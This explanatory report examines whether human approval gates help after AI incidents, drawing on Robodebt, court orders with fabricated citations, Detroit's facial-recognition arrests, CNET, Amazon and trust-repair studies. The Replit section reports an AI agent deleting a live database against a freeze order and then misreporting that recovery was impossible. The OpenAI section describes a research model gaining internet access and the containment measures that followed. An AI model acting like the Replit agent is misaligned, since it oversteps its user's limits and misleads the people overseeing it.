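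Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

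For uses such as the agency's, these duties take practical effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. None of the three articles specifies how many outputs to audit or how to measure reviewers. An organisation could therefore collect a lot of data on its model without measuring whether its caseworkers read the files.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services once used something close to an approval gate that prioritised cases. It compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer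 for details before the department demanded any money.

The scheme later known as Robodebt removed most of this work. It began with pilots in 2015 and expanded in September 2016. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, or only confirmed the employer's total, software spread the reported income evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year. It then compared each fortnight's average with what the person had declared, although the law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. Suppose someone earned $13,000 in six months and claimed benefits while unemployed for the other six. Averaging over the year would give them $500 of income in every fortnight, even when they had earned nothing, and the department would demand benefits back.

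The department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The software used fixed rules and no machine learning. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the software's simplicity made its harms entirely predictable.

The department had evidence of the fault before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. Government lawyers also warned that year that averaging might not be lawful. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could expect the software to use averaging for most people. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging,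 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The press, welfare groups, staff and their union then gave more warnings. The appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaged income alone could not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases as directed but continued to use averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

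An outside check also failed. The department paused the system in January 2017, and in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, reported that the system met legal requirements. The system then resumed, and ministers cited the report to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. In STAMP's terms, the Ombudsman was a controller that could have helped to stop the scheme but received false feedback.

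The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that this was not enough to establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The scheme was budgeted to save A$4.8 billion but cost a net A$565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

The Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". Officers who obtained pay records from employers would have stopped many of the false debts. But they would have had to review 20,000 cases a week, about 50 times as many as before, and officers told to accept averaged income would have approved unlawful debts. The commission also concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this scale.

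The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems and a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle and said it would consider creating such a body. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that nothing had changed on this point. Terry Carney, a law professor, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights and may help with systemic harm, but do little about the deeper structural causes. As a tribunal member, he had ruled against the department while the scheme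 was still running.

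## Approval gates as a response to an incident

Suppose the benefits agency's auditors discover that the model has been wrongly suspending seasonal workers' payments for six months. Each month, 400 seasonal workers lost payments without a caseworker opening their files, and 80 of them still qualified, for a total of 480 wrongful suspensions out of 2,400. Managers will want to announce something quickly, and "a person will now approve every suspension" is easy to promise and understand. Whether this helps depends on what caused the errors, how many caseworkers the agency has and what else it does.

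### Where a gate fits in the response

After an incident, an organisation has to contain the harm, investigate the cause, correct it and restore the service. A gate has a different use at each stage.

| Stage | What the agency does | What a gate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Stops the model from suspending seasonal workers | A hold, so that proposals already in the queue cannot take effect |
| Investigate | Finds that the model treats seasonal wages as permanent income | A set of held proposals for engineers to examine |
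| Correct | Changes how the model reads wages and reruns old cases | Little, because approving cases does not repair the model |
| Restore service | Lets the model propose suspensions for seasonal workers again | A check on errors that the correction missed |

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and prevention. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Respond means acting on a detected incident, and Recover means restoring affected assets and operations.

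By these definitions, a gate that lets the agency restart its model safely is part of Recover. If the agency keeps the gate after the model is working properly, it becomes an ordinary safeguard under Protect, and managers should have to justify its cost as they would for any other safeguard.

NIST's 2012 guide treated incident response as a cycle in which staff drew lessons after an incident and used them to prepare for the next. Nelson and colleagues say recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organisations should often share lessons as soon as they identify them. The agency could therefore start holding seasonal workers' suspensions for human approval on the day the auditors notice the pattern, before anyone knows the cause.

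The NIST guide concerns cybersecurity, and its examples include ransomware and stolen passwords. The agency faces no attacker, and all its computers are working normally. The guide's definition of recovery also leaves out the people harmed, so the agency could restore all its assets and operations and still owe money to hundreds of claimants.

The taxonomy in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* fits AI incidents better because it includes recourse and compensation for the people harmed. It also separates a shutdown from the recovery that follows, so switching a system off and later restoring it count as two actions.

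The stages of responding to an incident can overlap. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while the authority continued its investigation. An approval gate on ChatGPT's answers would not have helped, because the problem was how OpenAI handled data.

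### What organisations report doing

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* is also the largest source of evidence on how organisations respond. It covers 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract from each article the actions reportedly taken after the incident. The model found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32.

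The most common label was incident investigation, which applied to 2,250 entries, or about a third. Incident reporting was second, with 2,163. In the OECD's collection, the largest, the next most common labels were action by regulators and action by courts or police.

The taxonomy has no separate label for human review. It lists "professional review and oversight" as one example under the label for training and supportive measures, which also covers counselling for victims and media literacy programmes. That label applied to 972 entries (14%), but the total doesn't show how many involved a person approving outputs. GPT-5-mini was also given only the names of the labels, not their definitions, so it may have put some new approval steps under "Risk Management" or "Testing & Auditing". The study therefore can't show how often organisations add a gate after an incident.

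The researchers warn that they recorded what the articles reported, including promises and general advice to users. They did not check whether anyone carried out these actions or whether they worked. News coverage also favours lawsuits and fines over internal repairs, so a company that quietly added a gate would probably not appear in the data.

In one of the study's case histories, the technology news site CNET published AI-written articles and assured readers that a human editor fact-checked each one before publication. CNET eventually corrected more than half of the articles. If it had responded by promising that an editor would approve every article, it would have been promising what it said it already did.

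### Temporary gates, permanent gates and redress

A temporary gate is useful when an organisation has corrected a fault but doesn't yet know how well the correction works. Suppose the agency's engineers reduce the number of seasonal workers wrongly proposed for suspension from 80 a month to eight. If caseworkers review all 400 proposals and catch 60% of the errors, about three wrongful suspensions a month will go through. Without the correction, 32 would go through, so the gate is a poor substitute for repairing the model.

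A permanent gate needs a different justification, which is the harm a single mistake could do. For that reason, the company whose server agent nearly deleted the payroll database should keep requiring an engineer's approval for permanent deletions even after it fixes the fault. The incident may have alerted managers to the danger, but the danger existed before it and will remain.

Neither kind of gate helps the 480 people whom the agency has already wronged. To find them, caseworkers would have to reopen all 2,400 suspensions. At ten minutes a file, this would take 400 hours, and at a 60% catch rate they would find only 288 of the 480. Phoning each employer would find more, but at an hour a file it would take 2,400 hours. The agency could instead repay all 2,400 people immediately and check their files later. Everyone it had wronged would get their money, but so would 1,920 people it had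 rightly suspended.

Redress and the new gate therefore compete for the same caseworkers. An agency could easily put the gate first, because it is visible and concerns future cases, while the people harmed may not know they have a claim.

Air Canada's response to a chatbot error shows that an organisation can correct a system without compensating the person it harmed. As *When AI Fails, What's Next?* recounts, the chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. The airline admitted that the chatbot had misled him and said it would update the chatbot, but refused the refund. He received about C$812 only after a tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

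### Would the gate have stopped this incident?

Before an organisation adds a gate, it should work out whether the gate would have stopped the incident that prompted it. The chance of stopping a repeat is roughly

chance that the output reaches the gate × catch rate

If half of the dangerous outputs reach a gate and reviewers catch 60% of those, the gate stops 30% of all dangerous outputs. Better reviewers can't raise this above 50%, because they never see the other half.

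People who know how an incident ended are likely to overestimate the catch rate. The payroll database looks obviously important to anyone who has read about its deletion. A fairer test would mix the original output, with the names changed, with ordinary ones and give the set to reviewers who haven't heard about the incident. If 12 of 20 reviewers stop it, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. If only two stop it, managers should look for a different remedy.

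The reviewers in this test should have the same evidence, time and caseload as they would at work. Giving them an hour for one file would show whether they can find the error, but not how often a caseworker with a full queue would.

### Can reviewers bear the load?

Until engineers correct the model, holding the seasonal workers' 400 low-ranked suspensions for review would stop about 48 errors a month, as calculated earlier. If the agency can't hire anyone, caseworkers would have to skip 400 of their usual files to make time. At the average rate, they would miss 25 errors in those files, and probably fewer if they skipped the lowest-ranked ones, so the trade is worthwhile.

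If the agency promised that a person would approve every suspension but kept the same staff, reviewers would have to do the hurried two-minute reviews described earlier, which stop 60 errors a month instead of 126. The agency's response to a scandal about wrongful suspensions would therefore increase them, even though it could truthfully tell the public that a person now approved every suspension.

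Managers also need to plan for how long the gate will last. Staff may be willing to work overtime for two weeks, but recovery can take months. If the agency borrows caseworkers from the appeals team, the people it has already harmed will wait longer for redress.

### What evidence would justify lifting the gate?

When an organisation adds a temporary gate, it should decide what evidence would be enough to remove it. Otherwise the gate may become permanent, because no manager wants to be the one who removed it before the next incident. Or a manager under pressure to save time may remove it once public attention has moved on.

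The benefits agency can collect evidence fairly quickly because the fault was common, with one in five proposals in this group wrong before the correction. If auditors phone the employers in 60 cases after the correction and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. With 300 cases and no errors, the limit falls to about 1%. Those 300 calls would take about 300 hours of work, as much as running the gate takes in four and a half months.

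The auditors must count all the errors in the model's proposals, including those that caseworkers reject. If they count only the wrongful suspensions that take effect, a good gate will make a faulty model look safe. A fall in rejections is evidence that the model has improved only if caseworkers are still catching planted errors.

It is harder to tell whether a correction worked when the incident is rare. Suppose a server agent destroys an important database about once a year. Even if the company changed nothing, it would have a 78% chance of getting through the next three months without another loss (e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78). It would need three years without a repeat to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one a year. A few months without a loss are therefore weak evidence that the correction worked. The company would learn more by recreating the original conditions on a copy of the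 system and trying to make the agent delete the database again.

### Two federal judges and an unfinished draft

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case and attributed to the law four phrases that it doesn't contain, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. It also cited declarations from four people who are not in the court record.

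In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. His chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a citation check, but someone had posted this one before that review. Wingate said a second law clerk would now independently review every draft before it reached him. Staff would also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft.

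Three weeks before Wingate's order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had issued a faulty opinion in a securities case. According to a letter from Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, defence lawyers complained that the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited and misstated the outcomes of cases. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review process.

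Both chambers already had a review process, so the weakness was that a draft could become a public order without going through it. In the formula above, the chance that the draft reached the reviewer was zero. Adding a second clerk doesn't change that if someone can still post an unreviewed draft. To prevent this, the court's filing system would have to refuse any order without a record of the second clerk's approval, but neither judge's letter describes such a control.

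Wingate's printing rule is more promising than the extra reviewer alone, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It also applies to every draft, whether or not a clerk admits to using AI. Neals's ban depends on people obeying it, and the intern had already broken two rules. But printed cases would not have exposed the invented plaintiffs or declarations in Wingate's order. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the court record.

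If a clerk needs four minutes to check each citation, checking an opinion with 30 citations takes two hours. That is a modest delay for an opinion that took weeks to write, but more of a burden for a temporary restraining order, which a party may need the same day. A court could reduce the work by citing fewer cases in an urgent order, which would be safer than skipping the check.

The court issued a corrected version of Wingate's order within three days, but it still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Wingate did not say when the printing rule began, so the corrected order may have come before it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* describes a similar failure in California, where lawyers submitted a revised brief after a judge questioned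 their citations, but the revision still contained false ones. People correcting an AI error may fix only the mistakes someone has pointed out, so a corrected output needs a full review too.

On 22 October 2026, the federal appeals court for the region cancelled Wingate's later order, which had again blocked the law, and gave the case to another judge. It cited the fabrications and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. Robinson notes that Wingate had removed the original order from public view and that the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had filed a copy. Wingate said he had removed it so that nobody would rely on it in future cases. A court can prevent that by marking an order as withdrawn while keeping it available to anyone investigating the error.

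Neither judge set a condition for ending the new checks. That seems reasonable, because a false citation can harm people whether it comes from an AI tool or a clerk. The judiciary's general guidance, by contrast, will apply only until the judiciary develops a more permanent policy (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). The Administrative Office told Congress that this interim guidance, sent to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, recommends independent verification of everything AI produces. It also includes a reminder that those who use AI or approve its use are accountable for the work.

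Evidence for that policy may be thin. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts said it did not systematically track, nationally, cases in which judges had acted on suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings. Without a national count of such errors in judges' own orders, nobody will know whether the new reviews have made them less common.

### Detroit's rules on facial recognition

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry security camera image with his old driving licence photo. A state police analyst passed the match on as a lead, warning that it was not grounds for arrest. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of six photos, and a magistrate signed the warrant. Williams was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody.

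Several people had therefore examined or acted on the match before the arrest. Adding another approver would probably have made little difference, because all the evidence came from the same image. Facial recognition software selects people who resemble the person in the picture, so a witness who sees the match in a photo lineup is likely to choose the match too. The lineup then seems to confirm the match but adds little independent evidence.

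In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The arrest followed a facial recognition match and a photo lineup.

Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams addresses this weakness. It bars police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a lineup that directly follows one. Before they put a match in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. If this rule had applied in 2020, officers would have needed other evidence, such as phone location records, before showing Williams's photo to anyone.

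The rule improves the evidence at an existing gate instead of adding another approval. The extra work is easier to justify than it would be for 10,000 benefit files, because detectives already look for independent evidence as part of their job. The rule's weakness is that officers must judge which evidence is reliable. A tip that the suspect was "a large man" would fit Williams and many other people.

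Under the settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could find other people whom police had wrongly arrested, while the new rule covers only future arrests. A court can enforce the settlement for four years, so police could be free to relax the rules in 2028 whether or not the evidence supports doing so.

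### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Lemkin's instruction was not a gate, because the command could run without his approval. A gate built into Replit's software would have had a good chance of working, because Lemkin had just ordered a freeze and a request to delete anything would have surprised him. Other users might be less alert, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests.

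Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a different remedy. The company began separating the agent's development database from the live one. If the separation works, the agent can destroy a test copy but can't reach the real data. This protection doesn't require users to review commands or recognise dangerous ones.

Even with this separation, some approval is still needed. The user eventually has to move changes from the test version to the live application, and a faulty change could still damage live data. But the user can test a release and then approve it as a whole, instead of watching every command.

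Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and said Replit would refund Lemkin. Backups had already made most of the harm repairable. Replit could test the separation immediately by instructing an agent to delete the live database and confirming that it couldn't. There would be little reason ever to lift this restriction, because it barely inconveniences the user.

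### OpenAI's reviews of new models

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. The company also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

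These gates hold a whole model for approval instead of a single output. The workload is manageable because a company has far fewer models to approve than an agency has suspensions, and reviewers can spend much longer on each model. However, one mistaken approval could affect everyone who uses the model.

The reviews would not have prevented the September incident, because the model was still in research when it gained internet access. Other changes address the cause more directly. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which puts a human on the loop.

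The staged reviews may still be worthwhile because they could stop a dangerous model from reaching staff or the public, which would be a later and larger failure than the one that led to the pause. OpenAI would need different evidence for containment and for the reviews. Attempts to break out of containment can show whether a research model can still reach the internet, but not whether reviewers would recognise a model that is unsafe to release.

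### Amazon's disputed sign-off

In early March 2026, a fault left some customers of Amazon's website and app unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports. The Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the causes.

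The newspaper also reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about new safeguards. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises the reported rule, which would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon already reviewed code, so the rule would add an approval gate specifically for AI-assisted work.

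Amazon disputed this account. It told Rogelberg that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes Amazon's explanation that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

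If Amazon is right about the cause, a gate for AI-written code would not have applied, because a person wrote the change. A rule covering all AI-assisted changes might have prevented the incident, but only if the engineer had mentioned asking an agent for advice. The senior engineer would also have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date, because the change matched what the page said. Updating the page, or having the agent show the date of each source, would address the cause more directly.

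The reported gate could also have taken up much of senior engineers' time. For example, a senior engineer responsible for eight colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day would need a full eight-hour day to review all 40 at 12 minutes each. Wharton recommends senior review only for changes that affect critical matters such as revenue, legal compliance or customers' experience. That would reduce the load, though at a company the size of Amazon a large share of changes might qualify.

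Wharton nevertheless says Amazon introduced the additional senior reviews. The reported email and the company's denial could both be accurate if managers proposed the rule and then dropped it, or applied it only to some teams. Amazon could settle the question by publishing its approval rules and showing how often senior engineers have used them to stop a change.

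## Does human approval restore trust?

Suppose the benefits agency announces that a caseworker will now approve every suspension of a seasonal worker's payments. Managers hope this will win back the people who stopped trusting the agency after its 480 wrongful suspensions. That hope rests on five premises:

1. Trust fell because nobody checked the model's output.
2. A gate would catch outputs like the ones that did harm.
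3. The people who lost trust can see that it does.
4. Someone now answers for each decision.
5. The trust that returns is deserved, and it lasts.

The gate may be worth having even if some of these are false, because it stops errors regardless of what people think of the agency. But managers who expect it to restore trust need all five to be true.

### What people lose when they lose trust

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which they divided into ability, benevolence and integrity. A claimant is judging the agency's ability when they ask whether it can work out seasonal earnings, its benevolence when they ask whether it cares that someone missed the rent, and its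 integrity when they ask whether it tells the truth and follows its own rules.

A human approval gate is mainly evidence of the agency's ability. It may also suggest benevolence, since the agency is paying staff to protect claimants. It is weak evidence of integrity, because an agency that hid its errors for six months can assign reviewers without becoming more honest.

Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argue that after a serious failure an organisation has to constrain itself, with controls and penalties that make a repeat less likely, and show that it has changed, for example by apologising, compensating people and keeping its new commitments. Controls can remove the fear of another failure without giving anyone a reason to expect good treatment. The agency's approval gate is a control, while repaying the 480 people would be a way to show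 that it has changed.

Gillespie and Dietz also expect trust repair to fail if different parts of an organisation send conflicting signals. A manager who adds an approval gate but keeps a monthly target for suspensions sends such signals. Their theory is about employees' trust in their employer, and they present it as propositions for others to test.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* summarises Timothy Coombs's theory of how organisations communicate publicly in a crisis. An organisation can deny the crisis, diminish its own part in it, or rebuild its reputation through apology and compensation, depending on how much responsibility people attribute to it. It can add a human approval gate alongside any of these responses, including denial: "We are adding a human check, although the system worked as designed."

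### Trust before a failure

Much of the evidence that people want a human involved comes from people who haven't seen the system fail. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment. One follows the tool automatically, while the other has doctors review its plans. Studies of similar choices find that people are more comfortable with AI when a person takes part. People assume a human will catch mistakes, consider individual circumstances, explain the decision, listen to objections and take responsibility if something goes wrong.

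Naomi Aoki studied trust in the use of AI to prepare nursing care plans in Japan, in an online experiment published in 2021. People's initial trust was higher when they read that humans would remain in the decision loop. They were judging a new system, though, so the result doesn't show whether the same assurance would restore trust after a failure.

People can also be more willing to use an algorithm themselves when they are able to intervene. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores. About a third chose to use a statistical model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them a little. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. This suggests caseworkers may be more willing to accept a model if they can change its proposals.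 Claimants are in a different position because someone else makes the adjustment.

The result also suggests that people need little control over a system before they accept it. If a two-point adjustment reassures a forecaster almost as much as a ten-point one, a nearly powerless reviewer might reassure the public almost as much as an effective one.

In an earlier paper, from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. However, Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of this aversion. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that claimants object to software as such.

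### Why trust fell

Some claimants will be angry that nobody opened their file. Others may be angrier that the helpline told them the suspension was correct, or that their arrears took two months to arrive, and having a caseworker approve future suspensions addresses neither of these complaints.

Customers can have similar grievances. The Air Canada passenger described earlier wanted the refund that the chatbot had told him he could claim. If the airline had promised that a person would check the chatbot's future answers, he still would not have had his money back.

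Staff may have distrusted managers long before the public did. Robodebt's front-line workers and their union warned about the scheme while it was running. Giving them more decisions to approve would not have shown them that anyone would listen to the next warning. To judge managers' integrity, a regulator will want to know when they learned of the errors and whether they reported them honestly.

People do sometimes object to the lack of human judgment. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 400 adults that a leading American university had wrongly rejected hundreds of qualified Asian American applicants. Some read that employees had made the mistake, and others that an algorithm had. Participants thought worse of the university when the algorithm was at fault if the mistake concerned ratings of personality (an average score of 3.76, compared with 4.28 for employees), but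 the reverse was true if it concerned test scores (4.46 for the algorithm, compared with 3.99 for employees).

The lack of a human check is therefore a more plausible cause of distrust when a model assesses how a disability affects someone's work than when it adds up wages. The agency could find out what caused the distrust by asking the people it wrongly suspended what upset them most. If most of them mention the helpline, the agency should spend the money on the helpline first.

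### Whether a gate would prevent a repeat

Reviewers in the studies described earlier caught between 14% and 76% of the errors put in front of them, and an approval gate can't catch errors in outputs that bypass it. Staff will soon learn from their own work roughly how well the gate catches errors, and a regulator can ask for a test with planted errors. Claimants and customers usually have to rely on what the organisation tells them.

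The errors that reviewers miss matter for trust because the people affected will have heard the agency promise a human check and then lost a payment anyway. These errors will affect about 32 seasonal workers a month until engineers correct the model, and three a month afterwards.

With the gate, 32 people would lose payments instead of 80, and claimants who knew both numbers might give the agency some credit. But a person who still loses a payment and can't pay the rent experiences a failure, even though the total has fallen by 60%. The agency should start holding the files on the first day to protect people, but it should correct the model before advertising the gate as a reason for trust.

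### What each group can see

An approval gate's failures are more visible than its successes. If a caseworker misses a wrongful suspension of benefits, the claimant finds out within days, but if the caseworker stops it, the claimant is paid as usual and never learns that anything was wrong.

| Group | What they see anyway | What the organisation could show them |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Wrongful suspensions that got through | The reason for a decision, and a person who can change it |
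| Customers | A label or a press release | Results from an outside auditor |
| Staff | The caseload, and what happens after they reject something | Changes that managers made after staff reported a problem |
| Regulators | Complaints and incident reports | Logs, staffing figures and the results of planted errors |

The agency could make its successes visible by writing to claimants: "Our software proposed stopping your payment. A caseworker checked the proposal and rejected it." But this might backfire. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play students who needed a course schedule. A human adviser helped them, either alone or with an AI tool that checked the schedule. In half of the versions, the adviser at first did not notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. The adviser or the AI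 then found the mistake, so every student received a valid schedule.

People who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the same adviser again, although the mistake had done them no harm. They didn't trust the AI more for catching the mistake. It also made no significant difference whether the adviser asked the AI for help or the AI monitored the conversation automatically.

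This result may not carry over to approval gates, where a person checks software, because in this experiment software checked a person. The AI was also never wrong, and an invalid course choice matters less than a missed payment. Still, the result is a reason to test the letter on a few hundred claimants first. The letter might remind them that the software nearly stopped their money, and they might give the caseworker little credit for preventing it.

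Publishing monthly totals would be less alarming. Journalists and welfare groups could check a statement such as "We stopped 48 wrongful suspensions and later found 32 that we had missed." The total would be less useful without the number missed, because an agency could stop 48 errors and miss 500.

### Announcing closer supervision

In 2017, after an algorithm error led to antisemitic advertising on Facebook, the company's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised more human review of its automated processes. Srinivasan and Abi cite her promise as an example of a common response, and they tested a similar announcement.

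In one experiment, 368 adults read a news item about Fiat Chrysler recalling 4.8 million vehicles because of a fault in the cruise control. They were told that either an algorithm or employees had caused the fault. They then read that the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision of its manufacturing. The table gives their average attitude to the brand, where higher scores are more favourable.

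| Cause of the fault | More human supervision | More technological supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Employees | 4.63 | 4.15 |

After an algorithm's error, people thought better of the company if it promised technological rather than human supervision, by about a third of a standard deviation. After an error by employees, they preferred human supervision, though that result was borderline. Participants may have wanted the company to fix whatever had failed. If so, seasonal workers might be more impressed to hear that engineers have corrected how the model processes their wages than that a caseworker will review its mistakes.

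Everyone in the experiment who read about the recall also read a promise of more supervision, so human supervision might have improved attitudes a little, made no difference or made them worse. Managerial supervision of a factory also differs from a person's approval of each decision. Participants had not lost any money, and they gave their opinion of a carmaker minutes after reading about it.

Srinivasan suggests in *Sorry, Siri*, from the McCombs School of Business, that companies using human supervision may be wiser not to publicise it. A benefits agency could hardly follow this advice, because claimants have a strong interest in knowing how it decides whether to pay them, and an approval gate can't restore trust among people who don't know it exists.

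### CNET's fact-checkers

When CNET began publishing the AI-written finance articles mentioned earlier, in November 2022, it added a note to each saying that an editor had thoroughly edited and fact-checked it. In January 2023, the website Futurism drew attention to the articles and reported errors in them. CNET then reviewed all 77 and corrected 41. One of the corrected errors was a claim that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300.

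CNET said that only a small number of the 41 corrections were substantial and that the others fixed problems such as incomplete company names or vague language. Its editors may also have caught many mistakes before publication, but readers could not count those. Still, any attentive editor should have noticed the mistake about interest.

The label was the only part of the approval gate that CNET's readers could see, and it looked the same whether an editor had spent an hour on an article or a minute. Once the errors came out, readers had reason to doubt the software. The label made matters worse by also giving them reason to doubt what CNET said about its own work, so the errors began to look like a failure of integrity as well as ability.

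CNET paused the project and made its disclosure more prominent. In the new wording, CNET still said that editorial staff had reviewed and fact-checked the articles, which was the assurance that had just failed. Wikipedia's volunteer editors later stopped rating CNET's newer articles as generally reliable, partly because of the episode. When CNET's own staff announced a union in May 2023, they said that automated technology threatened their jobs and reputations.

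A better label would have included something readers could check. CNET could have linked each figure to its source, or had an outsider re-check ten articles a month and published the number of errors. Either would have given an editor a reason to check the arithmetic.

### Promises that cost something

In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) studied promises that carry penalties if broken. In one experiment, participants read a newspaper report about a real incident at a well-known musical instrument maker. Some then read that the company had volunteered to be monitored and penalized for any future dishonesty. Others read that it had accepted the same conditions after stakeholders demanded them.

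The company seemed more trustworthy when it volunteered to face penalties, but not when the penalties were imposed, although both gave it the same reason to behave well. In a further experiment, a voluntary offer also affected what people did when their own interests were at stake. Nakayachi and Watabe reason that a company volunteers for penalties only if it means to behave well and believes that it can.

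The benefits agency could attach a similar penalty to its gate by promising an extra $200 to anyone whose wrongful suspension a caseworker approves. Payments to seasonal workers would total about $600 a month if the engineers have corrected the model and $6,400 if they haven't. Because the promise would cost the agency much more if the repair didn't work, making it gives claimants some evidence that the repair works.

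An agency loses the advantage of volunteering a rule if it waits until it is ordered to adopt one. Detroit's rules on facial recognition came from a legal settlement, and on this evidence residents may give the police little credit for them. A regulator may instead prefer an imposed rule, which it can enforce, because an organisation can quietly drop a voluntary one. An agency could satisfy both the public and the regulator by volunteering first and then asking the regulator to make the commitment binding.

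Giving outsiders control can also increase trust. Nakayachi and Watabe describe a 1993 study by Paul Slovic of events that might increase trust in a nuclear power plant. The only one with a substantial effect was giving an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal authority to shut the plant down. The equivalent for the benefits agency would be a panel of claimants' representatives that could switch off the model. An approval gate staffed by the agency's own employees is a much weaker concession.

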